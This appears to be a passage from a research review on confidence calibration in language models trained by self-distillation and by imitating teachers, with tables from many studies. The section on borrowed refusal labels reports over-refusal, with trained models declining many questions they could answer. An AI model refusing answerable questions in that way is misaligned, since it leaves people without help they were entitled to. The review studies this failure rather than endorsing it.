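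A later study from the same group, *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), gives further evidence that overconfidence shrinks during ordinary distillation. After each response, Olmo-3-7B answered a separate prompt about whether the response would succeed. Over the course of SDPO training, the share of predicted successes that turned out to be failures fell from 75.3% to 34.2% on science questions and from 77.7% to 40.7% on tool use. A model that always predicted success would show a similar decline as its accuracy rose, so the drop is weak evidence that the model became better at judging its own responses. The direction of the error can also change with the task. In conversations with a simulated user, the model under distillation wrongly predicted failure more often than it wrongly predicted success.

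Zhang and colleagues also describe a "scaling law of miscalibration", because larger models are often overconfident too. After SDFT, Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all had a mean confidence near 1.0. Among commercial models from early 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.6 was both the most accurate on the science questions and the best calibrated, with an accuracy of 83.8% and a mean confidence of 0.838. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 71.9% and a mean confidence of 0.997. Such large differences between strong models suggest that training methods matter more than scale, but the developers haven't published enough about those methods to show which part is responsible.

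### Replacing the teacher's confidence

The remedy, calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), keeps the teacher's guidance on the answer and changes the confidence it passes on. For each training question, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample K answers from the student, without privileged context, and grade them.
2. Compute the student's success rate from the grades.
3. Take a response from the student and overwrite its stated confidence with this rate. Do the same to the confidence stated in the teacher's context.
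4. Train the student on the revised response with the same reverse KL loss as before.

If the student gets six of eight answers right, for example, "Confidence: 1.0" becomes "Confidence: 0.75" in both places.

The two replacements have different effects. At each token, the loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities given the text so far, so the number written in the response can't affect the target for its own first token. That target changes only because the teacher's context now contains 0.75, which the teacher tends to repeat. Overwriting the response matters for the later tokens. After "0.7", the teacher can predict "5", but if the response still began with "1.", continuing with the digits of 0.75 would make no sense. The method therefore depends on the teacher's tendency to repeat the number in its context, which may also have helped cause the problem.

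The reasoning comes before the confidence line, so the new number in the response can't change the targets for the reasoning. The edited number in the teacher's context could change them, but the researchers treat this effect as negligible, and the accuracy results support that assumption.

Because the student improves during training, the method keeps recomputing the success rates from fresh answers. SDPO already samples several answers per question, so this adds only the grading, while SDFT needs K extra samples. The trained student states its confidence in a single pass.

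Zhang and colleagues tried values of K from 1 to 32. Accuracy hardly changed, but the student stayed overconfident when K was 4 or less, and raising K above 8 helped little. A small K increases sampling error and also allows only a few different scores. With K = 1, every target is 0 or 1. A student that is right 60% of the time could then learn to write "1.0" in 60% of its responses, which is correct on average, but it would never learn to write "0.6". With K = 8, there are nine possible scores.

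The success rate is measured per question, so every answer to a question gets the same target, whether it is right or wrong. Training on this target can teach the student which questions it tends to fail, but not which of its answers to a given question are wrong.

For tasks without an automatic check, the researchers replace the success rate with the share of the student's answers that agree with an answer from the teacher. If the student gives the same wrong answer eight times, its answers all agree with each other, but none agree with the answer from a teacher that has the right one, so the target is 0. On Qwen3-8B with SDFT, this variant did almost as well as grading, with an ECE of 0.271 versus 0.266 on science questions and 0.240 versus 0.228 on tool use.

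### How well the replacement works

CaOPD lowered ECE and raised SPR in all eight settings, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the Brier score from giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the CaOPD student's accuracy.

| Model and task | Method | ECE without CaOPD | ECE with CaOPD | Brier score with CaOPD | Brier score of a constant |
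|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | 0.486 | 0.266 | 0.281 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDFT | 0.321 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.208 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | 0.429 | 0.176 | 0.260 | 0.247 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDFT | 0.304 | 0.177 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDPO | 0.157 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | SDPO | 0.298 | 0.133 | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDPO | 0.286 | 0.241 | 0.210 | 0.230 |
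| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | SDPO | 0.314 | 0.180 | 0.197 | 0.219 |

With SDPO, the student's scores beat the constant in every setting, so they contain useful information about individual questions. The scores are worse than the constant in three of the four settings with SDFT. The improvement over ordinary SDFT is large, but much of it comes from the student no longer stating 1.0 every time.

The average gap can hide these errors. For Qwen3-8B on tool use with SDFT, the gap shrank from 32.0 points to −0.7, which Zhang and colleagues call "exceptionally aligned". But the ECE was 0.228, so scores that were too high had cancelled out those that were too low. The tool-use test is also small, since its SDFT accuracies are all multiples of 1/68, which suggests 68 questions. The rise from 67.6% to 70.6% with CaOPD would then be two more correct answers.

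Two reinforcement learning methods, RLCR and CAR, instead add a penalty for miscalibration to the reward, but both reduce accuracy. RLCR's models were 3.8 to 8.7 points less accurate than models trained with GRPO, while CaOPD kept SDPO's accuracy. CaOPD also had the lowest Brier score in all four settings, although RLCR had a slightly lower ECE for Olmo on science questions (0.229 against 0.241).

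A more accurate model can have a lower Brier score even if its confidence is no more informative about which of its answers are wrong. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, CaOPD had a Brier score of 0.134 with 80.3% accuracy, CAR had 0.148 with 61.6%, and RLCR had 0.152 with 65.8%. Compared with using a constant confidence equal to each model's own accuracy, CAR's score was better by 0.09, RLCR's by 0.07 and CaOPD's by only 0.02. The reinforcement learning methods, CAR and RLCR, therefore produced more informative confidence in that setting. In the other three settings, CaOPD did best on this comparison too.

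### New tasks and further training

Zhang and colleagues also trained students with SDFT on one task and tested them on the other. They conclude that CaOPD teaches a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into a number, but the ECEs only partly support this.

| Training and test tasks | Model | Before distillation | SDFT | SDFT with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, then tested on science | Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 0.599 | 0.358 |
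| Tool use, then tested on science | Olmo-3-7B | 0.492 | 0.574 | 0.371 |
| Science, then tested on tool use | Qwen3-8B | 0.324 | 0.329 | 0.307 |
| Science, then tested on tool use | Olmo-3-7B | 0.367 | 0.381 | 0.320 |

CaOPD helped a good deal in one direction and little in the other. After training on science questions, Qwen3-8B answered 64.7% of the tool-use questions correctly with a mean confidence of 0.954, close to the 0.971 it had before any distillation. In all four tests, CaOPD's Brier score was between 0.315 and 0.378, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating a confidence of 0.5. For Qwen3-8B on science questions, SPR was no better with CaOPD than without it (0.348 against 0.353). Mostly a general lowering of confidence seems to have carried over.

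In another test, students trained on one task and then on a second. When Qwen3-8B trained on tool use and then on science questions, its ECE on the science questions was 0.126 with CaOPD and 0.513 with ordinary SDFT. In the opposite order, ordinary SDFT left Qwen3-8B with an SPR of 0 on tool use, meaning that no correct answer had a higher score than any incorrect one. CaOPD raised this to 0.510. CaOPD did less well for Olmo on tool use, where it made the student underconfident (mean confidence 0.427, accuracy 67.6%) and the Brier score rose from 0.294 to 0.331.

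Zhang and colleagues present these results as protection against "calibration forgetting". But they tested each student on the task it had trained on last, so the results don't show whether it stayed calibrated on the earlier task.

### Doubt lost during reasoning

A model can also express uncertainty in its reasoning, before it states a confidence score. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted uses of ten words that often signal doubt, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "check". They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, different amounts of help on 100 mathematics problems that it usually got wrong.

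| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The decline in doubt words is only partly due to shorter responses, because their rate also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens without help to about 5 with the full solution. This is reasonable for a model that has the solution, but a student trained on these responses learns to reason with little doubt on problems it hasn't solved.

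To test the effect, Kim and colleagues trained the model on 800 responses written either without help or with the full solution in view. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, accuracy was 54.8% before training, 51.0% after training on the unaided responses and 20.2% after training on the solution-guided ones. All the training responses were correct, so wrong answers can't explain the drop. But the guided responses were also much shorter (about 2,000 tokens against 12,000), and shortening reasoning changes more than how much doubt it expresses.

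In another experiment, the researchers used GRPO training, which involves no privileged teacher, and directly penalized the model for using any of the ten words, even in correct responses. Its responses became shorter and its performance fell, though less than with SDPO. This is better evidence that doubt helps the model reason, since words like "wait" often come just before it checks or abandons a step. It also means a student can lose accuracy by copying the teacher's certainty.

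The loss of uncertainty can compound when the teacher changes during training. SDPO normally updates the teacher slowly towards the student, so as the student becomes more confident, the teacher does too. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, updating the teacher shortened responses and reduced performance more than keeping it fixed did. Zhang and colleagues used the same update rate of 0.05, so this feedback may have contributed to their students' high confidence.

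Whether less doubt does harm depends on how varied the problems are. Self-distillation improves accuracy on the chemistry questions, which fall into six types that appear in both the training and test sets. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly raised its score on those problems while making its responses up to eight times shorter. With 512 problems, the shorter responses began to limit its training score. Even after training on the full set of about 14,000 problems, the model did worse on new competition problems than it had before training.

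This may explain why the overconfidence gap shrank in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where accuracy rose more than confidence. Self-distillation can lower accuracy on varied mathematics problems, and if it still raised stated confidence there, the gap would widen. Kim and colleagues didn't measure stated confidence, so this remains a prediction.

The correct solution may not be the main cause of these changes in style. In *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Shrestha and Tessier (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a teacher that saw either the correct solution or the solution to a different problem. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% with the correct solution and to 67.6% with the other problem's solution. Much of what a student learns from such a teacher therefore can't be information about the answer. Some of the teacher's certainty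 may also come from having a finished solution in its prompt, even one to a different problem.

### A separate, stronger teacher

In all these experiments, the teacher is the student's own model with more information. Yang and colleagues point out that the irreducible loss disappears when the teacher is a larger model that sees only the question, because nothing in the teacher's input is hidden from the student. In their experiments, the divergence from an external teacher fell steadily during training, whereas the divergence from a self-teacher soon levelled off.

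The first proposition doesn't apply directly here. A fixed teacher's success rate depends only on the question, so a student with enough capacity and data could learn it. To restore the argument, we have to assume that the student can't reproduce some of what the teacher knows, and treat that knowledge as the hidden context. The student's best guess at the teacher's success rate on a question is then the teacher's average success rate over the questions the student can't tell apart from that one.

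In the first proposition, averaging recovers the student's rate because the teacher and student are the same model. With a separate teacher, even that average is the wrong target, because it gives only the teacher's rate on a group of questions. This is too high for a weaker student even if no one selects helpful contexts. The third proposition therefore extends easily to this case, with "the teacher is more accurate" in place of "the contexts are helpful".

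The second proposition separately assumes that the stronger teacher's distributions are narrower than the student's. This is often true, since larger language models tend to have lower entropy, but it may fail on questions where the teacher's distribution reflects a difficulty that the student's does not.

For verbalized confidence, we must also assume that the teacher reads the student's answer and then states its own chance of success, rather than judging that answer. Lin and colleagues expect a similar bias in agents, where a confidence estimator fitted to the teacher will be too optimistic in situations the teacher can handle but the student can't. They add that whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents "remains largely untested".

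## Labels that describe what another model knows

A teacher's text carries information about what the teacher knows, even without a confidence score. A direct answer suggests that the teacher knew enough to answer, and "I don't know" suggests that it didn't. A student trained on this text learns to answer or decline according to the teacher's knowledge, which differs from the student's.

Suppose the student knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions. A stronger teacher knows those 50 and 40 more, while a weaker model knows only 30 of the 50. If the student learns to answer the questions the stronger teacher knows and refuse the rest, it will answer 90 questions and get 40 of them wrong. If it learns the same rule from the weaker model, it will make no mistakes but refuse 20 questions it could have answered.

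### Why imitation teaches a student to guess

*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (Leo Gao, 2021) describes both errors for models that imitate people. When the person knows a fact that the model lacks, the model is in the same position as a student without its teacher's privileged context, and it can at best average over the possible facts. Sampling from this average amounts to guessing the fact and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. For example, a biographer who knows where a painter was born writes "She was born in Lyon". A model that assigns Lyon and Nantes equal probability will name each town half the time, in the same plain style. Its token probabilities are calibrated, but the reader sees only one sentence, which doesn't show the model's uncertainty.

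A difference in ability has the same effect as a missing fact. In Gao's example, a model that imitates a person's use of a calculator will use it too rarely if the model is worse than the person at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to the fine-tuning of language models in a 2023 talk, which the news site The Decoder summarized. He compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that reads answers from the graph. If the graph contains the genre of Star Wars, training on the answer "Sci-Fi" teaches the model to use the graph. If the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training on the correct title, "Solo", teaches the model to answer even when the fact is missing. Schulman therefore predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would hallucinate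 (state invented facts) more often.

Busbridge and colleagues found that students trained on the teacher's most probable token were overconfident. The cause is similar, in that those students were calibrated for predicting the teacher's choice rather than the real text.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument with true facts instead of a teacher's text, which let the researchers control how many facts were new to the model. They collected 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S and counted a fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

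The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. If training stopped then, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy had dropped.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy at the peak | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts at the peak | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
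|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Only facts the model sometimes got right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

A linear formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86). Test accuracy in percent is about 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u, where k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown facts. For kinds of questions absent from training, the coefficients were 3.2 for k and −3.0 for u. Learning where unfamiliar places are located, for example, could make the model worse at naming the founders of organizations.

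Schulman's argument predicts more guessing on questions that the model can't answer. This experiment can't show that directly, because the models answered every question. It does show another kind of damage, in which the model gets questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns new facts, the words in those facts' answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which may help explain this damage.

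Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were unknown to the model. With training stopped at the peak, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It was right on 36% of all questions and wrong on 22%, whereas the model trained on the original answers was right on 43% and wrong on 57%. The refusals removed about five wrong answers for every right one. The labels were based on what the model itself knew, which would not be true of a teacher's refusals.

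### How models respond to unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose that a model finetuned on questions whose answers it doesn't know can't connect those questions to their answers, but can reduce its loss by learning what the answers look like as a group. It then gives this "blind guess" whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

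One experiment trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one of the training sets, the correct answer to unfamiliar questions was B half the time and C the other half. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model came to giving B and C a probability of 50% each, whatever the right answer was.

An experiment on TriviaQA compared three training sets. The first gave the correct answer to every question, and the model trained on it made more mistakes as questions became less familiar. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and its model refused more often as familiarity fell. The third had the same number of refusals but placed them at random, and its model refused familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. A student's refusals are therefore useful only if its training data places refusals on questions that the student itself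 finds unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when the reward for refusing was also −3, but learned to refuse when it was 0. If refusing earns 0, answering has a higher expected reward only when the model's own chance of being right is above 60%, so the reward depends on the student's knowledge rather than a teacher's.

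### A student that copies its teacher's level of detail

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested Schulman's prediction in a small trial with a stronger model as the teacher. The student was a 13-billion-parameter model that describes images, and the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4V. After training on about 1,200 of GPT-4V's long descriptions, the student mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before. The table gives the share of responses to 146 test items in which human judges found at least one error of each kind.

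| Model | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 21.9% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 55.5% |
| Student after distillation | 45.2% | 10.3% | 20.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4V | 22.6% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 45.9% |

GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects as the original student but made object errors in about the same share of responses. Yu and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's greater detail mainly to its higher image resolution and stronger language model. The student learned to write in nearly as much detail without either advantage.

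A longer description also has more chances for error. If each mention kept its original error rate and errors were independent, 1.8 times as many mentions would raise the object figure from 21.9% to 1 − 0.781^1.8, or 36%. The measured figure was 45.2%, which suggests the additional mentions were also less reliable. For errors of any kind, the same calculation gives 77%, slightly more than the measured 75.3%. Much of the increase may therefore come from the student making more claims, at about the same error rate per claim. That still fits Schulman's argument, since a student that recognized its limits would not have added so much detail.

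### Fitting the teacher or the text to the student

More recent work tries to reduce the mismatch before training. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, first checked whether the distillation loss steers students towards correct answers. They sampled 16 student responses to each question and compared the loss on right and wrong ones. With Qwen3-1.7B as the student, wrong responses had the lower loss on 36.3% of moderately hard mathematics questions when the teacher had 8 billion parameters, and on 34.7% when it had 32 billion. On SuperGPQA, a test of general knowledge, the figures were 59.7% and 65.6%, so using a larger teacher did not solve the problem. The loss is a sum over tokens, so differences in response length may explain part of these results.

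They then trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers and for staying close to a small model similar to the student. For comparison, they rewarded another teacher for moving away from the small model. The table shows accuracy on the mathematics questions.

| Qwen3-8B teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Accuracy of the Qwen3-1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | – | 52.6% |
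| Original teacher | 62.5% | 50.2% |
| Teacher moved towards the small model | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| Teacher moved away from the small model | 65.1% | 21.5% |

Both altered teachers were more accurate than the original, but one improved its student and the other made its student much worse. A teacher's fit with its student can therefore matter more than its accuracy.

The evidence about confidence is weaker. Zhan and colleagues describe students that stated falsehoods fluently and failed to recognize their own uncertainty, but all of these students had teachers that were deliberately made hard to learn from. The researchers suggest that the teachers learned to guess during reinforcement learning and passed the habit on, but they did not measure the students' confidence, so this is a hypothesis.

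*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) builds training text from the responses of the model being trained instead of a teacher's. For each prompt, the model writes a response before training, and a program splits it into single facts or reasoning steps. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks these against a reference answer. In a biography, HALT deletes only the false statements. In a mathematical solution, where later steps depend on earlier ones, it cuts everything from the first error onwards and writes "Unsure from here". To make the model more cautious, developers can sample several responses and build the training text from one of the worse ones.

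Using the most cautious setting, the researchers trained one Llama3-70B model on biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming. On average, 87% of the statements in its responses were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the responses were only about half as complete. HALT uses a stronger model only to compare the student's statements with a reference. The resulting labels describe what the student got right and don't depend on the stronger model's confidence.

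### Refusals borrowed from another model

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when refusals come from a different model. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat each TriviaQA question ten times and counted the question as known only if all ten answers were correct. This standard is strict, because a question that the model gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing. The training target for a known question was one of the model's correct answers, and for any other question it was a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond the model's knowledge.

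Cheng and colleagues built two more training sets in the same way from the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat, then trained a copy of Llama on each of the three sets. Llama knew the answers to 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions. A truthful response is either a correct answer or a refusal to answer a question that Llama doesn't know the answer to.

| Source of the labels | Correct answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Refusals of known questions | Wrong answers | Truthful responses |
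|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.57% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 6.00% | 74.75% |
| Mistral | 18.35% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 3.31% | 69.00% |
| Baichuan | 8.85% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 1.71% | 61.92% |

With Baichuan's labels, Llama refused about four-fifths of the questions it knew. It also gave fewer wrong answers, but a model that refused every question would give no wrong answers and would count as truthful on 54.95% of the questions.

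Llama's own labels also made it too cautious. It refused 65% of all questions, although only 55% were unknown, and it refused 43% of the questions it knew. Further training on pairs of better and worse responses (direct preference optimization, or DPO) corrected much of this, raising correct answers to 39.30% and truthful responses to 77.89%.

### Too many refusals, or refusals of the wrong questions

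Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs refusal data built from its own answers. But the sets built from other models' answers contained more refusals than Llama's own set, so the students trained on them may have done worse because they refused too often, because they refused the wrong questions, or both.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of having more refusals in the training set from the effect of placing them badly. Suppose the student refuses whenever an internal measure of doubt exceeds a threshold, and this measure is normally distributed with the same spread for known and unknown questions. More refusals would lower the threshold, while badly placed refusals would bring the two distributions closer together. The AUROC of the doubt measure is then Φ((z₁ − z₀)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ(z₁) is the refusal rate on unknown questions, and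 Φ(z₀) is the refusal rate on known questions.

| Source of the labels | Refusal rate, known questions | Refusal rate, unknown questions | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 42.7% | 84.1% | 0.80 |
| Mistral | 61.4% | 92.2% | 0.79 |
| Baichuan | 80.7% | 96.6% | 0.75 |

By this estimate, the higher refusal rate accounts for about nine-tenths of the loss in truthful responses with either set of borrowed labels. Llama told known questions from unknown ones almost as well when trained on Mistral's labels as when trained on its own. The difference of about 0.01 is close to the small advantage models had in predicting themselves in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments. Llama did worse at telling the questions apart when trained on Baichuan's labels than on Mistral's.

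The exact figures depend on the assumed distributions, so an experiment would be a more direct test. Researchers could relax the ten-out-of-ten rule for Mistral until its set had as many refusals as Llama's, then compare the students. They would also need to give both sets the same answers to known questions. The procedure implies that the borrowed sets use the other models' answers, which may also train Llama to assert facts it doesn't know.

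Neither Mistral nor Baichuan was a stronger teacher in this experiment, since each got all ten answers right on fewer questions than Llama did. A stronger teacher would err in the other direction, by training the student to answer questions it doesn't know. Llama-2-70b-chat, trained on its own labels, refused 33.5% of the test questions, about half as many as the 7B model. If the 7B model learned to refuse at that rate, it would answer at least 21% of the test set without reliable knowledge, even if it refused only unknown questions.

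### Confidence scores from a stronger model

A direct test would be to train one copy of a student on a stronger model's stated confidence and another on the student's own success rates, then compare the two copies' calibration and discrimination on new questions. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison, though one may exist.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) is the closest study, but all its labels come from the student's own original model. It trained three students that differed only in their confidence targets: a probe's predictions, the agreement rate among sampled answers, and the model's verbalized confidence. Each student reproduced the pattern of its labels, including on subjects outside its training data.

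The student trained on verbalized confidence barely changed. In the quarter of questions where the probe and the original model disagreed most, its stated confidence differed from the probe's prediction by 0.588 on average, compared with 0.575 for the original model. The student trained on the probe's predictions differed from them by only 0.164 on those questions. Students can therefore learn to state quite different confidence scores depending on their labels. But each of these labels reflected something about the student's own model, whereas a stronger teacher's scores also depend on knowledge the student lacks.

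Kang and colleagues trained models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the training answers to unfamiliar questions were correct, the models increasingly rated any answer as correct, even a wrong one, as new questions became less familiar. When those training answers were all wrong, the models moved towards rating everything as wrong. This suggests that if a strong teacher's confidence averages 0.9 on the questions its student finds unfamiliar, a student trained on such scores may learn to state about 0.9 whenever it doesn't know the answer.

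## Success estimates for partly finished work

On a long task, a confidence score for the finished answer can come too late for users to stop the work, help, or hand it to another model. They want to know partway through whether the work is likely to succeed. The chance of success depends on the remaining steps, and so on which model will take them.

### The chance of success depends on who continues

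In reinforcement learning, this quantity is a value function. For a model π and a history h, meaning the task and everything done on it so far, it is

V_π(h) = P(π finishes correctly | h).

*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) defines success this way for partly written solutions to mathematics problems. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses a related quantity for agents, Q_π(h, a), the probability of success if the next action is a and π chooses every action after it. The value V_π(h) is the average of Q_π(h, a) over the actions π might take next. It therefore depends on both the step the model is likely to choose and what the model can do afterwards.

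Definitions of the success probability for partly finished work often don't specify which model will finish it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines its target as the probability that the final answer is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. That probability has no single value under this definition, because it depends on which model writes the remaining steps.

Suppose the problem is to count the integers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 5. A half-finished solution correctly lists 333 multiples of 3 and 200 multiples of 5. The remaining step is to subtract the 66 multiples of 15, which were counted twice, to get 467. A strong model does this 95% of the time, so the half-finished solution has a value of 0.95 for that model. A weak model often just adds the two counts and answers 533. It gets the right answer only 30% of the time, so the same half-finished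 solution has a value of 0.30 for the weak model.

The models can also disagree about which start is better. Another half-finished solution establishes that every block of 15 integers contains 7 that qualify, and that 1,000 is 66 blocks plus 10 more integers. Suppose the strong model succeeds from here 90% of the time and the weak model 60%. The strong model then does better from the first start and the weak model from the second, so no rescaling that keeps the order of the strong model's values can produce the weak model's.

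*Reasoning Relay* (2025) measured how accuracy changes when one model continues another's mathematics solution. Llama-3.1-70B reached 61% accuracy when it wrote the whole solution. When another model took over at the 25% mark, accuracy was 42% with Llama-3.1-8B and 36% with Gemma-3-1B. Some of the drop with Gemma may come from an unfamiliar style of reasoning, since models generally did better at continuing solutions from their own family. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), letting the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash take just the last turn of Gemini 2.5 Pro's dialogues lowered the stronger model's performance by 11%.

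### How small differences compound

Suppose a model completes each step with probability s, given that all earlier steps succeeded, and can't repair a failure. It then completes n steps with probability sⁿ. It completes 20 steps 67% of the time if its success rate per step is 98%, but only 23% of the time if that rate is 93%.

| Steps left | Success at 98% per step | Success at 93% per step | Difference in points |
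|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.8% | 23.4% | 43.3 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 48.4% | 33.3 |
| 5 | 90.4% | 69.6% | 20.8 |
| 1 | 98.0% | 93.0% | 5.0 |

If the first model is the teacher and the second is its student, the teacher's estimate is most misleading at the start of the task, when a warning would be most useful.

The formula requires each step's success rate given that the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the steps' ordinary success rates can give a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that each succeed half the time, which gives a product of 1/4. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and never if one step needs heads and the other tails.

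In tests on ALFWorld, a simulated household, successful steps tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' success rates underestimated the chance of overall success. On shorter chains of questions, multiplying the agents' stated confidences overestimated it, because the agents were overconfident about individual steps.

Real agents can also repair mistakes. In the ALFWorld runs that contained an error, Qwen 3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B got back to where they had been before their first error about six times in ten. But fewer than one run in ten went on to succeed, because the repairs had used too many of the 50 allowed steps.

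### Labels from sampled completions

Process reward models score each step of a solution, usually to help a search procedure keep the most promising attempts. To train one, developers need a label for every step, and early projects paid people to write them. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used sampled completions instead. They cut each solution off after each step and had a model finish it eight times from that point. The soft label for a step is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any completion does and 0 otherwise.

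A soft label estimates the completer's value function, the probability v that a completion succeeds. A hard label tends to be higher because it counts a step as good if at least one completion succeeds. With eight completions, the chance of that is 1 − (1 − v)⁸, which is 0.57 when v is 0.1 and 0.94 when v is 0.3. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels for convenience and found that the choice made little difference to how well the model picked out good solutions. But scores trained on hard labels would be far too high as estimates of even the completer's probability of success.

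The completer was LLemma-7B, but the reward models still ranked solutions from much larger models effectively. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, choosing the solution a reward model scored highest out of 256 from DeepSeek-67B gave 93.3% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote.

Wang and colleagues wanted labels that match human judgement of whether a step is correct, and a strong completer is better for that purpose. On 160 steps they labelled by hand, larger completers came closer to the human labels. Removing the test questions from a completer's training data made its labels markedly worse. But a completer that is very capable, or has already seen the question, can succeed from points where a particular student would fail, so the right completer for predicting that student's success is the student itself.

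### Recalibrating on the target model's completions

Park and colleagues measured how far process reward scores are from success rates. Their main scorer was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they describe as the top small open model on a benchmark for process reward models. Six models wrote solutions to problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and the harder AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. To estimate the success rates, each model continued each of its own partial solutions eight times. The table gives each model's accuracy on whole problems and the scorer's ECE before and after recalibration.

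| Model that continues | MATH500 accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AIME accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
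| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |

Overestimation accounted for 71% to 92% of the original squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues say that the scores overestimate weaker models' chances of success the most, because the scorer's input doesn't identify the model that will continue the solution. The MATH500 results fit this, but on AIME the error was largest for the most accurate model and smallest for the least accurate. All six models failed most AIME problems, so the error there is close to the average score. The stronger models' partial solutions probably looked better and got higher scores, although they seldom led to a correct answer.

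The scores were also far too high before any work had begun. Park and colleagues used them to decide how many attempts a model should make at each question. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a model needs about log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts to have a chance C of at least one success. With C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. On MATH500 the original scores led to an average of 1.04 attempts for every model, so the estimated chance of success was 99% or more on nearly every question, even for Llama-3.2-1B, whose actual accuracy was 23%.

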